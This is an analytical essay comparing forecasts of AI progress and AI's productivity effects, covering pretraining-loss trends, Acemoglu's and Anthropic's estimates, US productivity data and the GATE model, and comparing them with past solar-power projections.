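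He adds that public estimates of the computation used to train Claude models have typically been too high. This would make estimates of algorithmic progress too low, because a method like Ho's attributes to algorithms only the progress that computation does not explain. Suppose outsiders correctly estimated the computation for the models of two years ago but put today's at three times the true figure. They would then calculate that algorithms improved by a factor of 6 a year when the true factor was about 10.

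Kaplan still describes computation as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Researchers need it to test new algorithms, and the value of some improvements may be apparent only in large experiments. A company with fewer chips might therefore discover less, even if it trained its final models cheaply.

### A learning curve for research

Economists often model research as a process in which each discovery makes the next one harder to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies this to AI. For efficiency, meaning how much research AI does with a given amount of computation, the result has nearly the same form as Wright's law:

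computation needed = K × (cumulative research)^(−r)

Here K is a constant and r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Tadepalli estimates r at 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. This is equivalent to a learning rate of 52%, with a range of 27 to 83%, in the terms used for solar panels.

This is probably the closest thing AI has to a learning curve, but it is far less certain than the 23% for solar modules. Tadepalli calculates r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research inputs, so r, like the exponent in Wright's law, doesn't show that one caused the other. Published estimates of efficiency growth also differ by a factor of ten.

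The value of r matters more for AI than a learning rate does for solar, because AI can do research. With r above 1, doubling the research effort more than doubles the research that AI can do on the same chips. If AI also learns to do new kinds of research task fast enough, progress speeds up without any extra chips or people. With r below 1, progress slows down. Tadepalli's central estimate is almost exactly at the threshold, and progress became self-accelerating in 49% of his simulations.

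### The break in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of progress in pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. The record uses pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, as its measure. This is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to each correct token, so lower is better. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates this with the prompt "I really like", after which the model assigns a probability to the next word, "chocolate". *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that AI companies use pretraining loss to set shared safety limits.

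OpenAI tested its models on its own unpublished code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and newer models below 0.8. A loss of 0.91 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of 40%. At 0.76, the loss at which OpenAI says groundbreaking results in mathematics began, the probability is 47%.

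In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the 13 models in this record for METR. Pretraining loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

Steady growth in computation should instead produce a curve that flattens. Under standard scaling laws, each tenfold increase in training computation removes a fixed percentage of the loss that can still be removed, about 19% in Gundlach and Fogelson's experiments. Each tenfold increase therefore reduces the loss by less than the one before. OpenAI must have made much larger training runs or found better algorithms or data, but the published chart doesn't include training computation, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

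The size of the break is also uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR gets a factor of 4 to 10 depending on how it fits the trend. Anthropic's loss fell faster in 2026 too, but the change is less clear. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz thinks the break is probably real, though he notes that OpenAI had little test data.

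### Two breaks that appear in different measures

General measures of capability show no matching break in early 2026. Their break came in 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, and it barely showed in pretraining loss. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists examples from Kaplan's post. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score (137 against 149).

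Kaplan's explanation is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which supplied much of the improvement in those years. According to Techkoll, METR researchers suggest a related reason, which is that models differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, and improving at this raises benchmark scores even if loss hardly changes. A forecaster who followed only loss would have thought progress nearly stopped between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Benchmarks showed nothing unusual when loss began to fall quickly, so a forecaster relying only on them would have missed that change.

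The earlier break is well documented. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to part of the record and checked how well each predicted the rest. A constant rate did worse than faster-growing curves on three of four measures. On those three, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast as other models. A constant rate was best on the fourth measure, a coding test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. The three measures on which progress sped up mainly cover programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because computers can check the answers. Progress on other tasks may not have accelerated as much.

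An industry-wide trend can also hide breaks at individual companies. In a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger Nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Each company sped up only once, so Anthropic's acceleration might be the delayed effect of reasoning models. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR instead thinks AI probably drove much of the acceleration, but it cites no decisive evidence and calls the cause uncertain. If Nostalgebraist is right, a model that treats the acceleration as the start of a feedback loop will overestimate future progress.

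### What a break does to a constant rate

OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Falling from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the rate before February 2026, but less than five months at the rate since. A model that assumes the old rate will soon be badly wrong, and its error will grow every month.

Refitting the trend may not fix this. Suppose progress is one unit a year for four years, then seven units in the fifth. The five-year average is 2.2, so a forecaster who uses it will predict less than a third of the next year's progress if the new rate continues. The IEA made a similar error when it raised the starting point of its solar projections but not their growth. But a forecast that uses only the latest rate will be far too high if 2026 was a one-off burst.

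AI progress may normally come in bursts. Two changes account for most of the progress that Gundlach and Fogelson's team reconstructed, and OpenAI says that another burst of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. If progress does come in bursts, a constant rate that is right on average will be too low during them and too high between them. Those errors would average out over time, unlike bias, but a forecaster with only three or four years of data can't easily tell the two apart.

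### How AI differs from solar panels as a thing to forecast

AI's quality changes along with its cost, whereas a solar panel from 2026 does the same job as one from 2010, so a lower price means cheaper electricity. A forecaster who tracks only the best AI models will see rising prices and may underestimate how widely last year's capabilities will spread, while one who tracks the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score will overestimate how cheap the newest capabilities will be.

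AI can also help with the research that improves it. Solar panels can't, although cheaper panels do raise demand. A model that assumes a constant rate of algorithmic progress leaves out this contribution, so its forecasts will tend to be too low as the contribution grows.

Only a few companies hold the data on AI progress, whereas solar prices are public and go back decades. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the public can't see what happens inside AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, so outsiders can compare the trends but not the loss values. A developer can also shift the numbers by changing how it trains or tests a model. When progress is fast, delays in publishing data make forecasts too low, as outdated prices did for solar power. But companies choose what to publish and have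 reasons to favor flattering results, which would make forecasts too high.

Shortages of computation or good training data would make forecasts too high, possibly by more than the shortage suggests. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that the usual model, which multiplies training computation by the quality of algorithms, is wrong because past algorithmic progress has helped large training runs more than small ones. Even if researchers suddenly produced much better algorithms, companies might have to wait for enough computation to benefit from them.

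Suppose training compute has grown 4× a year and better algorithms have multiplied effective compute by a further 3 each year, but growth in training compute now slows to 2×. A model that treats algorithmic progress as independent of training compute predicts that effective compute will grow 6× a year. In the extreme case where all the algorithmic progress came from larger scale, the gain from algorithms drops to about 1.7× a year, and effective compute grows only about 3.5×. After five years, the forecast is about 16 times too high, even though the forecaster correctly predicted the slowdown in training compute.

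## Do task-based estimates of AI's effect on productivity fix inputs that are moving?

Economists who estimate AI's effect on productivity often leave AI progress out of the calculation. They take what AI could do at a given date, estimate how much cheaper it makes various tasks, and add up the savings across the economy. The best-known estimate, also one of the lowest, is in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, where Acemoglu (2025) calculated that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP), or output per combined unit of labour and capital, by at most 0.66% over ten years.

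Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, took his evidence on cost savings from experiments with the AI systems of 2022 and 2023. If the savings grow as AI improves, his estimate of AI's effect on productivity has the same weakness as the energy models that kept using old solar prices.

### From one task to the whole economy

Acemoglu treats the economy as a collection of tasks, some of which AI makes cheaper. To get from tasks to the whole economy he uses a version of a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978:

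gain in TFP ≈ share of the economy in affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks

Suppose the economy spends $100, of which $4.60 goes to tasks that AI affects. If AI makes those tasks 14.4% cheaper, it frees $0.66, which can pay for something else. The same inputs then produce about 0.66% more.

Less obviously, the theorem implies that nothing else matters for small changes. When a task gets cheaper, firms do more of it and move workers between tasks. But in an efficient economy the last hour of work is worth about the same in every task, so moving a few hours adds almost nothing to total output.

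Each of the two numbers is itself a product. The 4.6% is 19.9% × 23%, and the 14.4% is 27% × 53%.

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy in tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | Ratings by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues of how much of each task AI could do |
| Share of exposed tasks worth automating | 23% | A study of computer vision by Maja Svanberg and colleagues |
| Labour cost saved per task | 27% | The average of two experiments, one with writers (40%) and one with call-centre staff (14%) |
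| Labour's share of the cost of these tasks | about 53% | Implied by the other figures |

The last input, the labour share, matters least. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024) reuses the formula with a labour share of 57%, taken from an earlier version of Acemoglu's paper. Using that share would raise the result only to 0.7%.

Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% may be too high because the experiments covered easy-to-learn tasks with clear measures of success. Many other tasks depend heavily on context and have no objective measure of success from which an AI could learn. Allowing for these hard tasks lowers his estimate to under 0.53%, which is equivalent to cutting the average saving by about a fifth.

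### Changing one input at a time

The 90% saving in this table means doing a task ten times as fast. The table is only an illustration, but it shows how much the estimate depends on each input.

| Inputs | Gain in TFP over ten years |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 0.66% |
| 40% of the economy exposed, not 19.9% | 1.3% |
| Labour saving of 90%, not 27% | 2.2% |
| All exposed tasks worth automating, not 23% | 2.9% |
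| Labour saving of 90% on all exposed tasks | 9.5% |
| All three changes | 19% |

The last row is 29 times the first, without any change to the theory.

The 40% comes from Alexander Arnon's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, published by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. Arnon started from the same ratings as Acemoglu, in which Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks into five categories by how much of each task AI could do: none, up to half, 50 to 90%, 90 to 99%, or all. For convenience, they also gave the categories scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Both economists counted a task as exposed only if AI could do more than half of it. According to Arnon, Acemoglu took the score of 0.5 to mean that AI could do exactly half of the task, so he excluded the whole 50 to 90% category.

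Arnon includes that category, giving its tasks a weight of 70%, and raises the weight of the next one from 75% to 95%. Together these changes double the exposed share of the economy. The increase doesn't depend on AI improving, so even an up-to-date version of Acemoglu's calculation could be too low by a factor of two. There is still a case for leaving those tasks out, because a worker who has to finish 30% of a task and check the rest may not save much time.

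The 23% seems more likely to go out of date. It is the share of vision tasks that were cheaper to automate than to leave to people, so it depends on the price of AI. *The Price of Progress* found that this price was falling fast for a given level of performance. Vision systems also tend to need custom data and engineering, whereas an office worker can use a chatbot without building anything, so 23% may have been too low for language models from the start.

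But the price of running the AI is only part of the cost of adopting it. *The AI Productivity Gap* (Adhikari, 2026) gives the example of a paralegal who earns $40 an hour and has a 20-minute drafting task. If AI saves five minutes, the gain is worth $3.33, and setting up the tool and checking for errors could easily cancel that gain. Cheaper AI would not help much here, but more reliable AI would, because its output needs less checking.

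The saving per task can change too. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* replaces the fixed 27% with a saving that increases with the computation used to train the model, based on an experiment with translators. This is sensible, but it assumes that larger models help other workers in the same proportion. According to the paper, translators are likely to benefit more than most from larger models.

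Arnon lets several inputs change over time, and his results are still modest. He assumes that the saving in labour costs grows from 25 to 40% over the coming decades, and the affected share of the economy from just under 10% to about 15%. He also adds an adoption rate based on how personal computers, the internet and cloud computing spread. Within ten years of a new technology's launch, 40 to 50% of workers typically use it, and adoption then slows. AI has spread a little faster so far, and 26% of American workers used it in late 2024.

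With these assumptions, AI raises TFP by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. Its contribution peaks at 0.2 percentage points a year in 2032, then fades as firms run out of new uses for it. So letting the inputs change does not guarantee a large effect. But Arnon's inputs change slowly compared with AI itself. Arnon assumes that labour savings take decades to rise from 25% to 40%, which implies that AI in the middle of the century will save no more on a typical task than ChatGPT saved the writers in a 2023 experiment.

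### An estimate from real usage

Early in 2026, Anthropic published a much higher estimate, based on what people actually use its model Claude for. Adhikari describes the method, in which Claude estimates, for each kind of task, how long a professional would need without AI and how long the user took with it. By these estimates, the tasks went 9 to 12 times as fast on average. Anthropic weights the logarithm of each speed-up by the task's share of wages and adds up the results, which gives 1.8 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. Allowing for tasks that Claude fails at, and for bottlenecks elsewhere in a job, lowers the figure to between 0.7 and 1.2 points.

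Adhikari compares this with Acemoglu's estimate and attributes the whole gap to the speed-ups, since both estimates cover 18 to 20% of wages. But his own comparison also shows that Acemoglu assumes only 23% of exposed tasks are worth automating. Anthropic applies no such filter, reasoning that people who use Claude for a task must already find it worthwhile. Removing the filter from Acemoglu's calculation would more than quadruple his result.

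The two formulas also treat large speed-ups differently. Suppose drafting takes up a fifth of a lawyer's time and AI makes it ten times as fast. The effect on output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily more of one task can make up for less of another:

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in output | Increase if drafting were instant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (tasks in fixed proportions) | 22% | 25% |
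| 0.5 | 34% | 56% |
| 1 | 58% | unlimited |

With fixed proportions, a lawyer who drafts faster still has to meet each client and attend each hearing, so the gain can't exceed the time that drafting used to take. Anthropic's unadjusted figure uses an elasticity of 1, which leaves out most of that constraint. Acemoglu multiplies by the share of cost saved, which is close to the fixed-proportions case. For a 27% saving the two formulas give similar results, but for a 90% saving they differ by a factor of two or three. A forecaster who updates Acemoglu's inputs therefore also has to choose between the formulas.

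Anthropic's figure also depends on a statistical cutoff. It includes only tasks that appear at least 200 times in the data, because the speed-up estimates for rarer tasks are noisy. Without the cutoff, the figure would be about 5 points a year.

The usage data probably overstate the gains. People bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well, whereas an experiment assigns tasks at random. Claude also estimates its own time savings, and such self-reports can be too high. Anthropic's employees, for example, reported a much larger coding speed-up than METR measured elsewhere.

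Controlled studies find much smaller savings. Arnon lists seven, with gains from about 10 to 55% and an average of around 25%. An early experiment with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, found that programmers worked 56% faster, but a later study of software developers using the same tool found that they completed 26% more tasks. The results don't rise steadily from year to year.

However, experiments take a long time to run and publish, so they nearly always describe old models. A randomised trial of GPT-4 can't measure what the models of late 2026 save, when AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day. Usage data probably overstate the gain on a typical task because users choose which tasks to use AI for, while experiments probably understate the current gain because the models have improved since. The true gain probably lies between the two estimates,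 which differ by more than a factor of ten.

### What the formula leaves out

Even with perfect inputs, the formula counts only savings on tasks that people already do. Arnon says his version omits changes in product quality, new products and tasks, and AI's effect on innovation. He points out that some of these could lower productivity. Acemoglu warns that some new tasks may be harmful, such as designing algorithms for online manipulation. Such tasks would add to measured output without making anybody better off.

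Research may be the largest omission from Acemoglu's estimate. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that he dismisses it in a single sentence, even though he claims to cover AI's economic impact as a whole. The essay suggests that productivity growth could double if more scientific fields relied on computation. American TFP has grown by about 1% a year since 2019, so doubling that rate would add more than 10% over a decade, about sixteen times Acemoglu's estimate. Nobody has yet measured such an effect, so the essay shows only that the omission could matter a great deal.

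Research may also add little to productivity at first. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, include research in their model and find that it raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030, even in their most extreme scenario. Physical tasks such as laboratory work slow research down, and extra ideas take years to accumulate. They say their model omits some important feedback between research and automation, so this estimate is probably a lower limit.

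Researchers have not settled how much bottlenecks limit growth over longer periods, and *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews several attempts to answer the question. Charles Jones, one of Korinek's co-authors, emphasises "weak links", steps that AI cannot easily improve and that come to limit everything else. But the review also describes a 2026 model in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. The result in such a model depends on how fast the automated share of tasks grows, a rate that Acemoglu's formula does not include.

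### The estimates side by side

Korinek and his colleagues wrote their paper for the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to a company that sells AI. They give three scenarios for 2030 and attach no probabilities to them. The scenarios differ mainly in how many tasks AI affects, how widely firms use it, how much it improves each task, and how far it replaces workers instead of assisting them. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP grows by 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

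They also compare their scenarios with earlier estimates. The investment bank Goldman Sachs predicted in 2023 that AI would add about 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, which corresponds to the substantial scenario. Estimates from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, are of the same order as the modest scenario.

Acemoglu's own view has barely changed. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, June 2026) reports that he estimates a productivity gain of 0.55% over the next decade, with about 5% of tasks profitably automated and GDP 1 to 1.5% higher. These figures may just be repeated from his earlier calculation. But if he now expects about the same gain over the ten years from 2026 as he did over the ten years from 2024, he has moved the starting date forward without changing the growth rate, as the IEA did with solar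 power.

The table converts all these estimates to an average effect per year and an effect after five years. The conversion for the three scenarios assumes that the gains build up over the five years to 2030.

| Estimate | As published | Points a year | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, as reported in June 2026 | TFP up 0.55% in ten years | 0.06 | 0.3% |
| Acemoglu, 2025 | TFP up at most 0.66% in ten years | 0.07 | 0.3% |
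| Arnon, Penn Wharton | TFP up 1.5% by 2035 | 0.15 | 0.6% |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest, 2026 | GDP up 1.6% by 2030 | 0.3 | 1.6% |
| OECD, 2024 and 2025 | Same order as the row above | a few tenths | same order |
| Anthropic usage data, adjusted, 2026 | Productivity up 0.7–1.2 points a year | 0.7–1.2 | 4–6% |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | Labour productivity up 1.5 points a year | 1.5 | 8% |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial, 2026 | GDP up 8.3% by 2030 | 1.6 | 8.3% |
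| Anthropic usage data, unadjusted, 2026 | Productivity up 1.8 points a year | 1.8 | 9% |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme, 2026 | GDP up 32% by 2030 | 5.7 | 32% |

Some rows measure TFP and others measure labour productivity or GDP, but this difference explains little of the spread. When TFP rises, firms invest more, and if capital earns a third of income, labour productivity eventually rises by about 1.5 times as much as TFP. Acemoglu's 0.66% for TFP would become about 1% for labour productivity, still far below Goldman Sachs's figure.

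Putting the estimates on the same dates changes some comparisons. Korinek and colleagues call the effect in their modest scenario only slightly higher than Acemoglu's estimate. The totals are similar, but their scenario reaches its total by 2030 and his takes ten years, so their yearly rate is at least twice as high. They also group a Penn Wharton estimate with the forecasts that match their substantial scenario, but Arnon's projection for Penn Wharton is much lower and closer to the modest scenario.

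Korinek and his colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults when AI would be able to do various tasks, how widely people would use it and how much it would help. When they entered the median answers into the model, the results were close to the substantial scenario. The survey measures what the public expects, but it isn't independent support for the scenario, since few respondents can have known much about these parameters.

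### What the productivity data show

American productivity is growing fairly fast. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that output per hour rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). In December the bureau raised this to 2.4%, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026). It also raised its estimate of annualised growth in the third quarter alone from 3.6% to 4.9%.

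How much of that 2.4% to credit to AI depends on what growth would have been without it. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) gives average growth in labour productivity for several periods, and each is a reasonable baseline:

| Baseline | Average growth a year | Left over from 2.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% | 0.9 points |
| 1987–2025 | 2.0% | 0.4 points |
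| 2019–2025 | 2.2% | 0.2 points |
| 2000–2007 | 2.7% | −0.3 points |

Changing only the baseline can therefore give anything from Anthropic's adjusted estimate to no effect. The recent baseline may already include some effect from AI, while the oldest period in the table includes the end of the internet boom, which also raised productivity.

Quarterly figures are too volatile to help much. The Productivity Institute headlined its review of the first quarter of 2026 *U.S. Productivity Growth Revival Appears*. The official estimate for that quarter was later cut from 0.8% to 0.3% (Quartz, 2026). The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics expects its third estimate of a quarter's growth to be between 1.1 points lower and 1.4 points higher than its first about 80% of the time. Most of the estimates in the table above are smaller than those margins.

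Labour productivity also rises when firms buy more equipment, and they have been spending heavily on AI. TFP excludes this effect, so it is closer to what Acemoglu and Arnon estimate. TFP grew by 0.8% in 2025, down from 1.5% in 2024. Labour productivity grew by 2.2% in 2025, of which 0.9 percentage points came from more capital per hour of work. Indeed Hiring Lab notes that software investment grew by 11.1% a year between 2019 and 2024, faster than investment in any other kind of asset. AI could therefore be raising output per hour through investment while TFP slows.

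The slowdown in TFP fits Acemoglu's estimate, but it would also fit a large effect that has hardly begun. Arnon's model has AI adding 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth in 2025, and in Korinek's scenarios nearly all of the divergence comes after 2027. The latest annual TFP figures end in 2025, before the fast progress of 2026. The 2025 figure is also preliminary, and revisions can be large compared with the effect Acemoglu predicts. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revised total factor productivity 2024* (2025) raised the estimate for 2024 by 0.2 percentage points, which equals three years of that effect.

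A rough calculation shows how long the wait might be. Suppose TFP growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of one percentage point, for reasons unrelated to AI, and economists somehow know what the average would have been without AI. For an effect to stand out at twice the standard error, they would need (2 ÷ effect)² years of data:

| Effect on growth | Years of data needed |
|---|---|
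| 0.07 points a year (Acemoglu) | about 800 |
| 0.15 points a year (Arnon) | about 180 |
| 0.7 points a year (Anthropic's lowest adjusted figure) | 8 |
| 1.5 points a year (Goldman Sachs) | 2 |

National statistics could thus confirm a large effect within a few years of its arrival, but they could never confirm one as small as Acemoglu's. If he is right, the most we could learn from them is that no larger effect has appeared, year after year.

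Comparing industries might work better, because AI should raise productivity most where it can do the largest share of the work. In Arnon's estimates, it could automate 76% of tasks in office and administrative jobs but only 9% in construction. The industry figures for 2025 don't show an obvious pattern yet. TFP rose in only 7 of 19 major industries, led by wholesale trade, according to Targeted News Service. Wholesalers employ many sales and office workers, but they also depend on trade and inventories, which fluctuated that year.

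### Capabilities or effects?

Economists surveyed in 2026 by Ezra Karger and colleagues expected large advances in AI but GDP growth of only about 2.5%, close to the recent American average. They disagreed mostly about what a given level of AI would do to the economy, and less about what AI would be able to do. This suggests that better capability forecasts would leave much of the argument unsettled.

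In Acemoglu's formula, this moves attention from the saving per task to the share of tasks worth automating, and to the bottlenecks that the formula handles only crudely. Two economists can agree that AI will draft contracts ten times as fast and still expect very different growth, because one thinks firms will reorganise around the faster drafting and the other thinks contracts will wait just as long for a signature. A newer estimate of the saving per task, in place of the 27%, would not resolve their disagreement.

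Acemoglu puts more weight on capabilities. He told Lichtenberg that very large productivity gains from automation would require "something close to AGI", meaning AI that can match people at nearly all kinds of work, and that he doubted this was near. He argued that current models still do badly at much real-world work, including anything that requires reading social cues or connecting distant ideas. If the AI Futures Project is right to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, AI could meet his condition for large gains well within the ten years his estimate covers. His inputs would then be out of date by his own standard, whatever the productivity statistics showed.

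## Does GATE inherit the weaknesses of climate-economy models?

Acemoglu and Arnon had to decide in advance how much of the economy AI would affect. GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, calculates that share from the amount the world invests in AI. Epoch AI released it in March 2025 and calls it an integrated assessment model, like the climate-economy models that projected too little solar power. As in most of those models, a single imaginary planner makes the decisions, which in GATE cover the whole world's spending.

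With GATE's default settings, world output grows by 23% in 2027, which is far from the flat solar projections. But several of GATE's technical inputs are cautious in the same way as those of the energy models, so it can underestimate the pace of AI progress while overestimating economic growth.

### The loop from investment to output and back

The paper that presents the model, *GATE* (2025), describes a cycle with four steps:

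1. Investment buys computing power. The stock of physical compute, Q, grows by what the planner buys and loses 30% a year as chips fail. Effective compute is C = Q × S, where S is the efficiency of algorithms. Research spending raises S, and it also raises the amount of compute that a dollar buys.
2. Effective compute automates tasks. The planner divides C between training better AI and running the AI that exists. The share of tasks that AI can do starts at 10%. Once training compute passes a threshold, the share rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute until it reaches 100%.
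3. Automation raises output. In automated tasks, AI workers add to the human ones. The model combines the labour in all tasks into one quantity, T = (average of Tᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where Tᵢ is the labour in task i and ρ sets how easily one task can replace another. Output is then Y = A × T^0.65 × K^0.35, where K is ordinary capital and A is TFP, which stays constant.
4. Output pays for consumption, ordinary capital and further investment in AI.

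The planner chooses all the spending so as to maximise the lifetime welfare of a typical household, which depends on how much it consumes.

### The settings that matter most

Under GATE's default settings, full automation requires 10^36.5 effective operations. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10^25. In GATE, AI can make up for as much as 2.5 orders of magnitude of missing training by computing longer on each task. With that allowance, the automated share starts to rise when training reaches about 10^28 operations, and each further tenfold increase adds 15 percentage points.

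GATE assumes that in early 2025 the world could devote 10²⁸ operations a year to AI, so a planner who put all of them into one training run would almost reach that threshold within a year, without buying any new chips. In reality, competing companies each have only a fraction of the total.

The next setting is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, about 0.6 by default. At that value, the tasks AI can't do limit how much automating the others can raise output. Epoch took the default from estimates for the whole economy, not for pairs of tasks. The table shows the most that output could rise if AI labour were unlimited in the automated tasks and ordinary capital stayed the same. The lowest elasticity in GATE's recommended range is 0.17.

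| Share of tasks automated | Elasticity 0.6, workers switch tasks freely | Elasticity 0.6, workers can't switch | Elasticity 0.17, workers switch tasks freely | Elasticity 0.17, workers can't switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.8× | 1.4× | 1.3× | 1.05× |
| 50% | 3.1× | 2× | 1.7× | 1.1× |
| 90% | 45× | 10× | 6× | 1.35× |

Adjustment costs make it expensive to expand AI compute quickly, because chip factories take about two years to build. Under the default formula, doubling the world's stock of AI compute within a year costs ten times the normal price of the chips, and quadrupling it costs 100 times.

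Finally, the planner has perfect foresight. It knows from the beginning how much compute every task requires and that AI will eventually do them all, so it will pay for chips years before they earn anything.

### 23% growth and $25 trillion

Three months after GATE's launch, Potlogea and Ho (2025) reported in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth in the model can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks. It passes 30% a year, their threshold for "explosive" growth, when the automated share is between about 50 and 70%. They had not expected such fast growth so long before full automation.

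In the default run, the planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. Epoch AI's launch post for *GATE* (2025) had given a figure of 20%, nearly $20 trillion, and called it unrealistic. The planner invests this much because the world pays its workers roughly $50 trillion a year and AI eventually does all of their work in the model, so reaching that point even slightly sooner is worth trillions.

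Epoch built three optional add-ons to make the model less aggressive:

- The research add-on lowers the apparent return on research, because companies can't capture all of its benefits.
- The uncertainty add-on makes investors unsure how many tasks AI will ever be able to do.
- The labour add-on stops workers from moving out of automated tasks.

With all three switched on, growth still reaches 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak, and becomes explosive around full automation.

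The research add-on barely changes investment in 2025, perhaps because it applies only to research and much of the money buys chips. Making investors uncertain about the limit on automation lowers investment to about 15% of world output. But according to Epoch AI's documentation, the true limit in that version is always the highest one that investors consider possible.

Potlogea and Ho also report that growth typically still accelerates greatly with much stronger bottlenecks between tasks. But their run with all three add-ons keeps the default elasticity of 0.6. In the table above, automating 30% of tasks still produces a sizeable gain with either low elasticity or immobile workers, but a gain of only 5% with both. The finding that growth accelerates despite frictions may therefore depend on which frictions the modeller combines.

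### What happened in 2025 and 2026

Actual investment was far below the $25 trillion that GATE's planner spends in 2025. OpenAI's Stargate project, a $500 billion commitment to AI infrastructure, would cover 2% of that. GATE starts from an estimate that major AI firms spent about $200 billion in 2024. Even if their spending had grown fivefold in 2025, the planner's figure would be 25 times too high, an error of +4.6 doublings. The IEA's 2010 projection of solar capacity in 2017 had an error of −2.2 doublings.

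Growth is harder to compare, because Potlogea and Ho give a default figure of 23% for 2027 but none for 2025 or 2026. To reach 23%, world growth would have to rise to almost eight times its recent average of about 3%. American output per hour rose by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, with no sign of an approaching surge.

GATE's investment path clearly failed to match reality, but the slow growth so far doesn't count against its link between compute and automation. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with under 10²⁶ operations. If algorithms have improved by a factor of 3 to 6 a year since the start of 2025, those runs were equivalent to at most about 4 × 10²⁷ effective operations, still below the 10²⁸ at which GATE's automated share starts to rise. Other companies may have trained larger models, but with roughly this much compute, GATE would imply little extra growth by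 now.

According to Epoch's documentation, GATE calculates the best possible investments, which can differ greatly from today's. Potlogea and Ho admit that they don't fully understand why the gap is so large. They suggest possible causes including companies' inability to capture the benefits, fear of future regulation or taxes, the unknown cost of robots, and conformism among investors. They also accept that investors may see something important that the model leaves out.

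### Too slow or too fast?

Epoch obtained two outside reviews of GATE. The economist Ben Golub called it "an impressive achievement" and recommended publishing the paper. He particularly liked its distinction between better algorithms, which make every existing chip more useful, and better hardware, which helps only when someone buys new chips. As far as he knew, no earlier economic model had included this distinction.

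Golub's main objection is that GATE uses one fixed number to describe how AI and people complement each other. An AI that handles routine work can make experienced staff more valuable at first, but later supervise or replace them. He thought letting this relationship change could alter many of the model's predictions. He also wanted more attention to new kinds of work, such as taking part in trials of AI-developed drugs.

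He pointed out that a market could invest more or less than the planner would. Companies that hope to win a monopoly may invest too much in the short run. Companies also ignore the risks that AI creates for everyone else, so it isn't obvious that the world spends too little on AI research.

Ryan Greenblatt, by contrast, thought GATE was too conservative. He considered its assumptions about research equivalent to ignoring AI that is faster or better than people, and he called them "fatal". Even GATE's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his median. He also noted that the model leaves out the computation that companies use for research experiments, which he believed was more than they used for training or for useful work.

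This slowness arises because research in GATE depends on money. AI speeds up research by making the world richer, not by doing it faster or better for the same budget. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that algorithms could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew by about 1,000%. METR's assessment of Anthropic makes Greenblatt's criticism look stronger, because the company's progress sped up, probably with AI's help, without unusual growth in the world economy.

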